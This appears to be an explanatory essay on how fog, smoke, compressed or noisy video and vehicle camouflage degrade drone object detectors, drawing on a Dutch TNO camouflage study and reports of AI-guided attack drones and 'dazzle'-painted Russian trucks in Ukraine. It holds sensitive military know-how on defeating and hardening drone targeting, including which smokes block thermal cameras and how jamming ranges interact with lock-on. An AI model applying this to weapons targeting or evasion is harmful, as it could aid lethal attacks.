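observed brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. A tank and the trees just behind it are at nearly the same distance, so the fog adds the same amount of light to both. That light cancels when we subtract one brightness from the other, and what remains is the original difference multiplied by t. If contrast means this difference in brightness, it falls with distance as

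C(d) = C0·e^(−βd)

where C0 is the contrast without fog. The value of β comes from the visibility. A common convention defines visibility as the distance at which contrast drops to 2 percent, which gives β = 3.912/visibility, because e^(−3.912) is 0.02.

At 500 m visibility, β is 3.912/500, or about 0.0078 per metre. A target keeps e^(−0.78), or about 46 percent, of its contrast at 100 m, about 10 percent at 300 m and 2 percent at 500 m. Suppose the tank and the trees differ by 50 of the camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air. In this fog they differ by 23 levels at 100 m, about 5 at 300 m and 1 at 500 m. A detector can still learn the tank's pale outline at 100 m, but ordinary camera noise would probably hide it at 500 m.

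In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured how much of the accuracy lost to fog training can recover. They added ten densities of artificial fog to colour video of drones. They trained one copy of YOLOv5m, a detector with about 21 million parameters, on clear images only and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy images. The table gives mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 for some of the densities. Its last column compares the points that fog training recovered with the points that the clear-trained copy lost.

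| Fog density | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7 | 51.5 | – |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 | 63% |
| 0.07 | 18.8 | 46.3 | 73% |
| 0.09 | 8.8 | 40.8 | 67% |
| 0.12 | 3.8 | 24.3 | 39% |
| 0.14 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 13% |

In light and moderate fog, most of the loss came from the detector's unfamiliarity with fog, since a detector of the same design recovered it after training on foggy examples. In the thickest fog, this training recovered very little. A better model or more data might recover some of the remaining loss, so it is only an upper limit on the loss due to information the fog destroyed. Training on fog also lowered the score in clear weather by 5.2 points.

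The detector trained on clear images failed mainly by missing drones. It found 92 percent of them in clear air and 38 percent at a density of 0.07, but the boxes it drew stayed about as accurate. Its performance did not drop more for small drones than for large ones. The researchers had expected it to, and they call the result inconclusive because the detector was trained on reduced images.

These densities can't be converted into metres of visibility because the fog recipe doesn't use real distances. It makes the fog thickest at the centre of the image, where the camera operators had kept the drones. In a single check with evenly spread fog, the clear-trained detector fell from 49.2 to 11.4 over the same range of densities, a severe but less extreme drop. Artificial fog may also make retraining look too effective, because it fades the noise in a clear photograph along with the target, whereas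 a real camera would add fresh noise to an already faint target.

Another approach is to clean the image before it reaches the detector. A dehazing program can make a foggy image look more like the training data, but it cannot add information about the target that the image lacks. Pouladi and colleagues tested this approach with three sizes of YOLO11 and a dehazing network called DehazeFormer. They also scored drone tracking in video. A perfect score is 1, and each missed drone, false alarm or confused identity lowers it. In one video, the smallest detector, trained on clear images, scored 1.00 in clear air, 0.27 in moderate fog and 0.99 after dehazing. The moderate fog had therefore left enough information to track the drone almost perfectly. In the densest fog, the same detector scored zero, and dehazing raised its score only to 0.28. A copy of the detector, half of whose training images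 were foggy, scored 0.57 in that fog without dehazing.

Once a detector had trained on foggy images, dehazing added little and sometimes lowered the score slightly. This was true of all three detector sizes. The larger ones generally did slightly better in fog, but the training images mattered more than size. Dehazing would also require a small drone computer to run another network on every frame, while fog training adds no work during the flight.

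### Smoke

The fog formula assumes that the air is equally murky everywhere, but battlefield smoke usually forms banks and plumes. The loss of contrast therefore depends on how much smoke lies between the camera and the target, and hardly on the distance between them. A bank 20 m thick with a density of 0.2 per metre lets through e^(−4), or about 2 percent, of the contrast, whether the tank behind it is 50 m or 500 m from the camera. *HorusEye* (2026), a study of images from emergencies, models smoke as a grey layer whose opacity varies from place to place. Such a layer can hide a turret but leave the tracks visible, so a detector has to recognize a vehicle from only some of its parts.

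Wind can also open a gap in real smoke for a second or two, and a detector working on video may find a tank then even if most frames are useless. The smoke's colour matters too, because black smoke from burning fuel darkens the scene, while a white smokescreen brightens it.

Some smokes that hide a tank from the eye don't hide it from a thermal camera. The droplets in fog oil, a traditional smoke screen, are generally too small to block much of the long-wavelength radiation that thermal cameras detect. Phosphorus smokes block part of this radiation, and their burning fragments add hot clutter to the image. To block thermal cameras reliably, armies use graphite or brass flakes. Natural fog can also block them if its droplets are large enough. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports that dense fog and light rain hampered both ordinary and thermal cameras when drone sightings closed London's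 Gatwick Airport for 36 hours.

### Damaged video

How damaged a drone's video is when it reaches the model depends partly on where the model runs. A model on the drone receives images straight from the camera, while one at the ground station receives them after compression and transmission over a radio link. An onboard model can also face a mismatch if engineers train it on footage recorded at the ground station, because the images it receives in flight are cleaner than those it was trained on.

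Low resolution and blur affect both models. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a 7-metre tank 1 km away covers about 12 pixels. Many small detectors first shrink the image to 640 pixels across, which leaves the tank with 4. The finest grid in the YOLO detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested has cells 8 pixels wide, so the tank would span only half a cell. Their YOLOv8l missed 71 percent of drones smaller than 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 34 percent of those between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32. Retraining can't recover detail lost in the shrinking, but a detector that accepts larger images can keep it, if the drone's computer is fast enough.

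If the same camera turns at 60 degrees per second with a 1/50-second exposure, each point in the scene smears across about 35 pixels, three times the length of the tank. A 1/1000-second exposure reduces the smear to under 2 pixels but admits a twentieth of the light, so blur is hardest to avoid at night. Levy Birkental and colleagues quote a 2024 benchmark of drone detection in which YOLOv5m's mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.50 fell from 95.6 to 21.9 under heavy motion blur and to 47.9 in torrential rain.

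Video compression saves data by storing fine detail coarsely and by recording most frames as changes from other frames. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) compared three formats for road video. A format that compresses each frame separately needed about 88 megabits per second. H.265 needed about 5, but the detector then found significantly fewer objects. H.265 also hurt detection much more than the older H.264. According to *Inter-Feature-Map Differential Coding of Surveillance Video* (2024), compression can remove edges that a detector needs, and the most sensitive videos include those with very small objects or objects that blend into the background. A camouflaged vehicle filmed from high up looks small and also blends into the background. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) proposes sending low-quality video to show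 where an object is, along with a few sharp still images to identify it.

When packets are lost, a single gap in the data can spoil several frames in a row, because many frames depend on earlier ones. *Video QoE Metrics from Encrypted Traffic* (2025), which did not study drones, found that packet loss made frame rates lower and less steady but had little effect on the quality of the images that arrived. A detector could then work perfectly on an outdated picture. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its video freezes for half a second, the drone moves 10 metres before the picture updates.

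Many small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a live camera feed, still send analogue video because the equipment is light, cheap and fast. Interference appears in this video as horizontal bands and flickering brightness. Amorim and Proença (2026), in *AnalogDepth*, recorded 11,412 samples of this noise and used them to retrain a model that estimates distances from images. Across six indoor test flights, training with the recorded noise reduced the error by an average of about 25 percent. Artificial noise with the same average mix of coarse and fine patterns reduced it by 10 percent, and plain random noise of the same strength made no difference. The experiment did not include a detector, but it suggests that engineers should train on interference recorded from the actual radio instead of generic noise.

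Interference can also affect an onboard model. *MonoRace* (2026) describes an autonomous racing drone whose long camera cables picked up electrical noise during hard acceleration. On each of ten flights, between 8 and 75 percent of the images were corrupt, and two of the flights ended in crashes. In one crash, the camera failed completely. In the other, the drone flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next. The drone kept flying through most of the interference because its software ignored the corrupt parts of each image and corrected its position whenever a good frame arrived.

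### Testing many kinds of damage

Most tests of this sort are based on ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes it as 75 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults. These are 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) applied the same idea to overhead photographs and added clouds copied from real satellite images.

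Medeiros and colleagues applied these corruptions to thermal images. The table shows the scores of three versions of Faster R-CNN on the pedestrian images at the highest corruption strength. The first was trained only on colour photographs, and the second was also fine-tuned on thermal images. The researchers made the third by averaging the parameters of the other two, with no further training.

| Damage | Colour training only | Thermal fine-tuning | Average of the two |
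|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 |
| JPEG compression | 57.2 | 88.9 | 92.6 |
| Pixelation | 4.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Motion blur | 26.4 | 78.3 | 86.8 |
| Random noise | 59.2 | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| Fog | 59.6 | 50.9 | 84.5 |
| Low contrast | 47.5 | 0.0 | 10.6 |

In the low-contrast row, the fine-tuned detector scored zero and the colour-trained detector scored 47.5. The pedestrians were still detectable, so this is unusually clear evidence that the fine-tuned detector failed because the images looked unfamiliar rather than because information was missing from them. Fine-tuning had removed an ability the detector previously had. A team that fine-tunes a general detector on its own thermal footage could cause the same loss without noticing, because the score on ordinary test images goes up.

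Averaging recovered most of the loss in fog but little of it at low contrast. A mixture weighted 80 percent to the colour-trained parameters and 20 percent to the fine-tuned ones did better at low contrast, scoring 50.6 there and 93.9 on undamaged images. It takes no more computation to run than a single detector. However, the fog in this test is a filter designed for colour photographs, and real fog affects thermal radiation differently. The same method gave smaller gains on thermal images from a car, where even mild noise cut the fine-tuned detector's score from 77.6 to between 13 and 28, depending on the type of noise.

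## Camouflaged vehicles in a Dutch experiment

Crews camouflage vehicles with branches, nets and patterned coverings. In a September 2026 study, Stein and colleagues, from the Dutch research organization TNO and Radboud University, measured how much this camouflage harms a detector trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP. The researchers then used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to copies of the training pictures, which recovered about 44 percent of the loss.

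### A 30-point loss

Stein and colleagues fine-tuned the detector, MM-Grounding-DINO, on only 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 types of tank, howitzer, troop carrier, scout car and truck. *An Open and Comprehensive Pipeline for Unified Object Grounding and Detection* (2024), which introduced the detector, puts its earlier training at 61.8 million examples, counting repeats, from four general collections.

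The test used 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web. These show seven of the 15 types: the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle and the Fennek scout car. All but the Fennek have tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, so they are easy to confuse. Another 190 photographs show the same seven types without camouflage.

| Camouflage | Test images | Vehicle types | mAP | Points lost |
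|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 7 | 86.6 | – |
| Foliage | 93 | 7 | 54.1 | 32.5 |
| Netting | 141 | 7 | 60.4 | 26.2 |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 4 | 75.4 | 11.2 |
| All three together | 303 | 7 | 56.8 | 29.8 |

(The combined score is not an average of the three above it. mAP gives every vehicle type equal weight, and three of the seven types have no multi-spectral images to raise their scores.)

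Multi-spectral camouflage is meant to hide a vehicle from thermal cameras and radar as well as from the eye. Saab, which makes camouflage, argues in *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* that a covering that works visually may still stand out to thermal or radar sensors. The Dutch test used only ordinary colour photographs, so the 75.4 doesn't measure how well this camouflage hides a vehicle from those sensors.

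The vehicles are harder to name than to find, so the combined score of 56.8 doesn't mean that the detector missed 43 percent of them. Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and Stein and colleagues say that the vehicles generally remain clearly visible. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, found evidence of this when they trained another detector on the same 360 photographs. It scored 83.1 on uncamouflaged vehicles when a box needed an overlap of only 0.50, and 77.1 when averaged over thresholds up to 0.95. That gap is small for a detector, so its boxes were accurate and most of its mistakes were probably wrong names.

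Camouflage therefore mainly made the Dutch detector confuse one armoured vehicle with another. Some of these confusions matter much more than others, but mAP counts mistaking a Leopard 2 for an M1A2, another Western tank, the same as mistaking it for a Russian T-90.

### Why covering the outline does more damage

Stein and colleagues attribute the difference between the camouflage types to shape. Branches and nets hang over a vehicle's edges, breaking up its silhouette and hiding parts such as the barrel. Multi-spectral camouflage changes the surface texture but leaves most of the edges and contours in place.

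The first layers of an image network typically detect edges, which are sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine the edges into parts. A gun barrel, for example, appears as two long parallel edges. A leafy branch across it cuts them into short pieces and adds many new edges at random angles, so the combined edges no longer resemble a barrel. Repainting the barrel, however, can leave both edges intact.

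According to the older view, image networks rely mainly on texture. In an example from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018), a network labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an Indian elephant. If the Dutch detector worked that way, multi-spectral camouflage should have done the most damage, but the result was the opposite.

The newer tests by Burgert and colleagues fit the Dutch result better. Their Swin transformer, a larger relative of the image network in the Dutch detector, kept 91 percent of its accuracy without texture and 71 percent when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. MobileNetV3, a network for phones with about 5 million parameters, kept 76 percent without texture but only 22 percent after the shuffling. With a coarser three-by-three grid, which moves parts around but leaves more of them whole, it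 kept 80 percent. Intact parts therefore seem to matter more than the complete silhouette, and foliage could hurt a small model more than it hurt the Dutch detector. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a version of EfficientNet with 30 million parameters kept only 24 percent in the six-by-six test.

The damage also depends on how the cover is spread out. *The Problem of Fragmented Occlusion in Object Detection* (2020), a border surveillance study, points out that leaves can obscure every recognizable part of an object, even the smallest. Detectors of that time failed to find objects behind foliage even when the cover was moderate. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) drew grey shapes over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. One of their models, which matches images to written names, identified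 81.0 percent of the vehicles when nothing was covered. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 points when six vertical bars hid about 80 percent of the picture, and by 60.2 points when thin streaks of artificial rain hid the same share.

A bold pattern can add false edges to a surface, which blurs the distinction between surface and outline. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) tested this with YOLOv4-tiny, a detector small enough for many edge devices. They pasted a picture of the same man into a bush scene and a city scene, at many positions and in different suits. The detector's average confidence that he was a person, counting a miss as zero, was 0.85 when his suit was a single colour and 0.55 when it had an irregular, blotchy pattern. Matching the suit's colours to the scene made less difference, with averages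 of 0.63 for suits that matched and 0.77 for suits that didn't.

One of the patterned suits worked better up close than at a distance in the city scene. The researchers suggest that its high-contrast patches made an arm or another body part seem to be missing when the man was near. Some trucks in Ukraine carry zebra stripes, another high-contrast pattern. The patterns did not significantly slow six observers who searched for the man, so they affected the detector more than they affected people. These confidence scores come from one man and two scenes, and we can't convert them into mAP.

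Fine-tuning on clean photographs could also have contributed to the loss of accuracy in the Dutch experiment, much as thermal fine-tuning ruined a detector's performance at low contrast in the experiment by Medeiros and colleagues. Van Woerden and colleagues tested this with a model that identified 55.6 percent of uncovered vehicles before fine-tuning. Retraining only its final layer on clean images raised this to 84.0 percent, but with artificial snow over 30 percent of the picture, the retrained model scored 43.1 percent and the original 49.1. Retraining all the parameters gave 93.3 percent on uncovered vehicles, and that version did at least as well as the original at every level of snow, so fine-tuning on clean images doesn't always make a model worse on covered vehicles.

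### Adding camouflage to the training pictures

Real photographs of camouflaged vehicles are scarce, so Stein and colleagues made artificial ones. They gave an image-editing model each training photograph and a written instruction to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage while leaving the vehicle and scene unchanged. They compared two publicly downloadable models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev. Applying the three kinds of camouflage to 360 photographs produced 1,080 edited pictures per model.

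Each edited picture kept the vehicle name from its original. A general-purpose detector drew new boxes, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by eye. They also found faults in about 10 percent of the pictures, where the editor had added a second vehicle, removed or enlarged a barrel, or put camouflage where it could not hang.

Removing the faulty pictures had no meaningful effect. The detector scored 67.1 with the filtered Qwen pictures and 69.9 with all of them. The second score is the best overall in the study, but the difference is within the variation between training runs.

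In the last step, the researchers mixed edited and real pictures. A quarter of the training mix was edited, and the rest were the original 360 photographs, each repeated about nine times. The researchers trained the detector three times on each mix, with different random starting conditions, and averaged the scores.

As a much cruder baseline, they also tried drawing evenly spaced black bars over the photographs instead of camouflage, hiding 20 to 40 percent of each one. The table gives mAP on real test photographs. "Tuned Qwen" is the editor after the researchers trained it further on real camouflage.

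| Added to the training mix | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars, 25% | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux, 25% | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen, 25% | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Tuned Qwen, 25% | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Tuned Qwen, 50% | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

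Camouflage had lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points, and training on the Qwen pictures recovered 13.1 of them, or 44 percent. The recovery was 62 percent for foliage and 55 percent for netting. This training didn't lower the score on uncamouflaged vehicles, whereas training on fog lowered the clear-weather score in the experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues.

Training with black bars recovered 5.8 points, or 19 percent of the loss, even though the bars look nothing like camouflage. Some of the benefit therefore comes from practice with partly hidden vehicles, which forces the detector to use whichever parts remain visible. Realistic camouflage recovered more, especially for foliage, where training with Qwen's pictures scored 15.6 points higher than training with the bars. When half of the edited pictures had black bars and half had Qwen's camouflage, the score was again 69.9,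 so mixing in the bars did not improve it.

*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar pattern for civilian vehicles. An older detector, Faster R-CNN, scored 77.2 on fully visible vehicles and 24.6 on those under the heaviest cover. Training on pictures with blank patches raised the heaviest-cover score to 33.3, and training on pictures with real objects pasted over the vehicles raised it to 45.6.

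Training on too many edited pictures made the detector worse. When all the training pictures came from Flux, it scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones. Stein and colleagues think it had learned to rely on small faults that the editor leaves and real photographs lack, which would be a shortcut like those described earlier. For example, Flux drew its camouflage more sharply than the photograph around it, though blurring the pictures didn't help. With Qwen pictures alone, the detector scored higher, with 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles and 72.4 on uncamouflaged ones. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this kind of loss the synthetic-to-real gap. Fokkinga and colleagues also found it with pictures generated from scratch. Their detector scored 57.7 when trained only on generated pictures, 83.1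 when trained only on real ones and 85.9 when trained on both.

### Teaching the editor about multi-spectral camouflage

For multi-spectral camouflage, the first attempt at training on edited pictures lowered the detector's score from 75.4 to 70.9 with Qwen and to 66.5 with Flux. Branches and nets are common in the general image collections that editing models learn from, but multi-spectral coverings are specialized military equipment, so the researchers had to describe their appearance in words. The results looked less realistic than the artificial branches and nets, which meant the detector was trained on camouflage that didn't match the real covering.

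They therefore fine-tuned Qwen on real examples, using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the model's original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

W + s·B·A

where s sets the strength of the correction and A and B are two much smaller tables. For multi-spectral camouflage, B was 64 columns wide and A was 64 rows high. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers, while A and B together hold 384,000. With so few numbers to adjust, a small set of examples can be enough.

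Training the editor required pairs of pictures showing the same vehicle before and after it was camouflaged, and no such pairs existed. The team made them by taking real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, having Qwen remove the camouflage, and choosing the most plausible results by hand. The "before" picture in each pair was therefore artificial and the "after" picture was real, so the editor learned to reproduce real camouflage. Fourteen pairs were enough for multi-spectral camouflage, and the team used 37 for foliage and 24 for netting.

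The multi-spectral score rose to 76.5 when the tuned editor altered a quarter of the mix, and to 79.8 when it altered half, which is 4.4 points above the detector with no artificial camouflage. Black bars on half of the mix gave a score of 77.3. The black-bar score varied by about 5.5 points between training runs, so the tuned editor's advantage could be chance.

The gain for multi-spectral camouflage came with a loss for the other types. The overall score fell from 69.9 with the original Qwen editor to 67.5 with the tuned one, and then to 64.9 when the share of edited pictures doubled. The foliage score fell most, from 74.2 to 68.9 and then 62.9. Doubling the share also lowered the overall score with the original editor, to 61.5, so fine-tuning was only partly responsible. The team had trained a separate correction for each type of camouflage, so they could have used the tuned editor for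 multi-spectral pictures and the original one for the rest, but they did not report testing that mix.

They also didn't report adding the real camouflaged photographs directly to the detector's training set. Some of the 75 photographs used to tune the editor show vehicles outside the 15 types, so not all would have been usable. But the first few thousand night images made a large difference in Xu's experiment, and a few dozen real examples might do the same in a training set of only 360.

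### Small test sets and a large detector

The fall from 86.6 to 56.8 is much too large to be due to chance in which photographs the researchers found. If we treat each test image as either right or wrong, which is only roughly how mAP works, the standard error is about 3 points for the 303 camouflaged images and 5 points for the 93 foliage images. The 6-point difference between foliage and netting could therefore easily be chance. The multi-spectral result is harder to compare because it covers only the Leopard 2, M1A2, CV90 and Fennek. Stein and colleagues compare it with the uncamouflaged score for all seven types, so the true loss for these four could be larger or smaller than 11 points.

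The score of 69.9 may be slightly too high, because it is the best of several mixes and the researchers seem to have compared them on the same test images. With the original Qwen, the score was 69.9 with a quarter of the pictures edited, 61.5 with half and 63.8 with three quarters, and this uneven pattern suggests some luck. However, the researchers chose which version of each detector to keep by its score on uncamouflaged vehicles, which may have made the repair look less effective than it was.

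It is also unclear how much of the remaining 16.7-point gap anyone could close, since branches hide some details completely. Training a detector on many real camouflaged vehicles or testing human experts on the same photographs would give a better idea of the limit, but the study includes neither.

The photographs differ from what a drone's camera would record. A drone often films a vehicle from above and from so far away that it covers only a few pixels. Finding the vehicle is then much harder, and preventing that is the main purpose of camouflage. The Dutch scores give little indication of how well a model would find vehicles in such images.

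The detector is also larger than most edge models. MM-Grounding-DINO keeps the design from *Grounding DINO* (2023) almost unchanged. That design combines an image network, Swin-T, with a text network, BERT-base, which have about 28 million and 110 million parameters. YOLOv10-S, a typical small detector, has 7 million, according to *GTR* (2026). Stein and colleagues tested only one detector and warn that the gains from artificial camouflage may not carry over to other detectors.

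A small detector could lose more than 30 points, partly because of its design. Most YOLO models rely largely on convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels first and slowly builds up to the whole picture. A transformer can compare distant parts of the picture earlier. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a convolutional model and a transformer of similar size. Both identified 34.8 percent of uncovered vehicles. Averaged over every level of artificial snow, from none to complete cover, the transformer kept 60 percent of that accuracy and the convolutional model 38 percent.

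Larger models also did better in the tests. In one family, a model with 90 million parameters kept an average of 56 percent of its accuracy across five kinds of cover, and one with 1.88 billion kept 77 percent. But the larger model received images with twice as many pixels in each direction, which may account for part of its advantage.

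## AI-guided drones and zebra-striped trucks in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine carry a small computer that can steer them to a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies that make such systems. One of these companies, The Fourth Law, sells a camera and circuit board for about $50 to $100. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian trucks with bold white stripes began to circulate. The stripes were apparently meant to keep the drones' software from recognizing the trucks. Stein and colleagues measured how much branches and nets degrade a detector's performance, but nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for the stripes.

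### Following a target and recognizing one

Most modules on small drones follow a target that a pilot has already chosen. When The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around it. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's boundary. The pilot also chooses the target with the VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) cites the developers of Russia's Tyuvik attack drones, who say that a pilot chooses the target for those drones too.

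Other modules find targets on their own. ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, has a detector that its maker trained on publicly available data to recognise infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and armoured vehicles. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that much Ukrainian vision software relies on free programs such as YOLOv8.

A simple tracker stores the patch of pixels under the pilot's marker and searches each new frame for the patch that differs least from it. Suppose four pixels on a truck have brightness levels of 60, 60, 180 and 60. If the truck enters shade that halves its brightness, the levels become 30, 30, 90 and 30, which differ from the stored patch by a total of 180. A sunlit piece of roadside with levels of 90, 90, 120 and 90 differs by only 150, so the tracker jumps to the roadside. Dividing each pixel's brightness by the patch's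 average solves this problem, because the truck's pattern is then the same in sun and shade. It doesn't help if the shadow covers only half of the truck or a tree hides part of it.

The tracker also has to keep updating its stored patch, because a truck looks ten times wider from 30 metres than from 300. If a branch covers part of the truck during an update, the branch becomes part of the patch. After several such updates, the tracker may follow the trees instead of the truck.

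A tracker like this needs no training images of its target, so it can follow a vehicle that its developers never saw. A detector can find a truck again after it comes out from under the trees, but only if the truck looks enough like the training images. A change in a truck's appearance can therefore affect tracking and detection very differently.

| Change | Following a chosen target | Recognizing a target unaided |
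|---|---|---|
| New paint or an unfamiliar vehicle | little effect | may miss or misname it |
| Shadows or trees across the target | may drift off it | may miss it until it is in the open |
| Similar objects close together | may jump to the wrong one | may find them all, but not know which one the pilot wanted |
| Fog, rain or darkness | shorter range | shorter range, and worse still if the training images lacked these conditions |
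| A short break in the video | may lose a moving target | little effect once the video returns |

Some modules combine the two. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognizes a target as it passes through shadows or tree lines, whereas simpler trackers follow a set of pixels. Recognition should make tracking steadier, but it could also cause trouble with vehicles that look unfamiliar.

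### Range and success figures

CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. It also gives 2 km as the distance for locking on to a target. Locking on is easier than recognition because a pilot can lock on to a target that appears too small for any software to identify. CSIS doesn't explain how the combat average was calculated, what share of targets the software recognized at each distance, or how many false alarms it raised.

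A Ukrainian drone maker gave a much less favourable account in May 2025. He had tested machine vision for almost two years and said that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognize targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. All the main figures come from people who make, buy or use the systems.

| What the figure describes | Figure | Where it comes from |
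|---|---|---|
| Recognition range | 300 m earlier, 1 km on average in combat, up to 2 km at best | CSIS, largely from interviews with officials and makers |
| Automatic lock-on by ZIR | 1 km | CSIS's profile of the maker |
| Recognition through a first-person-view drone's camera | fails at 500 m | a drone maker, cited by the Institute for the Study of War |
| Strikes that succeed without and with autonomous navigation | 10–20% and 70–80% | CSIS, largely from interviews with officials and makers |
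| Hits by one brigade before and after using The Fourth Law's products | 20% and 80% | Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent |

Different cameras could explain much of the disagreement about range. A cheap analogue camera might record the equivalent of 700 pixels across a 120-degree view. At 500 metres, a 7-metre vehicle would then cover only 3 pixels, compared with about 23 for a camera with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees. Three pixels are probably too few for any detector to identify the vehicle, so a better camera or a narrower lens would help much more than retraining.

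Lock-on range matters because of jamming. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from 1 km away does so well before it reaches the jammed area. If fog cuts that range to 250 metres, the drone may lose contact with its pilot before the software locks on to a target.

The success rates in the table measure how often drones hit their targets, not how often software identifies a target correctly. A guidance module can raise these rates just by keeping the drone on course after the radio link fails. Azhnyuk described his figures as preliminary, and he sells the product. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

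### Shadows, rain and moving targets

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. Its clearest example of a failure is a January 2024 video in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A tracker drifting off its target could explain this, but the video doesn't show the cause. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets.

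The drone maker who complained about cameras also said his drones had trouble following moving targets. He called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on the small drones used along the front. On fixed-wing drones that fly further, he said, final guidance normally worked. Both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so a pilot can keep control all the way to the target.

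Accounts of weather's effects also give few numbers. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the main obstacles to target recognition. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report, mentions developers' warnings that their software reacts differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. In the same report, a pilot with the call sign Mex credited the software with a hit on what appeared to be a tank about 20 km away. He said he could set a rough destination and let the drone refine its approach once the target came into view.

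The Kyiv Independent watched a test on a training field in which light rain blurred the camera of a D4 attack drone. The drone was using pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft to find a parked car. It flew off course for about 20 minutes, then recovered and reached the car. The operators never touched the controls. In combat, a target might have driven away during the delay.

The training data also limit what these models can do. Bondar said that Ukraine's huge archive of drone video comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras, and that models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian. According to CSIS, drone makers can ask Ukraine's defence ministry for footage that matches their own drone's altitude, camera and resolution, then train a small model on it inside a protected system. The ministry's team found that several small, specialized models analysed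 drone footage much more accurately than a single general one, though CSIS gives no scores.

### Stripes on the supply roads

By 2026 AI-guided drones were no longer rare. Early that year, Ukraine's Azov corps began attacking supply trucks far behind the front with fixed-wing drones, including the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI "guidance and targeting". The phrase doesn't specify how often the software found the target and how often it only tracked one that a person had chosen.

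In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says that an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where onboard software takes over navigation and looks for military equipment. The ministry also claims the software can tell real equipment from decoys.

The striped trucks appeared in the middle of this campaign. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified them as Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, painted with either fairly straight zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Both patterns cover most of the truck, including the tyres. Reporters called this "dazzle" paint after the bold shapes that the British navy painted on its ships from 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. A drone that steers by live video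 doesn't have to make the same estimate, so how well dazzle worked at sea is poor evidence of how well it works on trucks.

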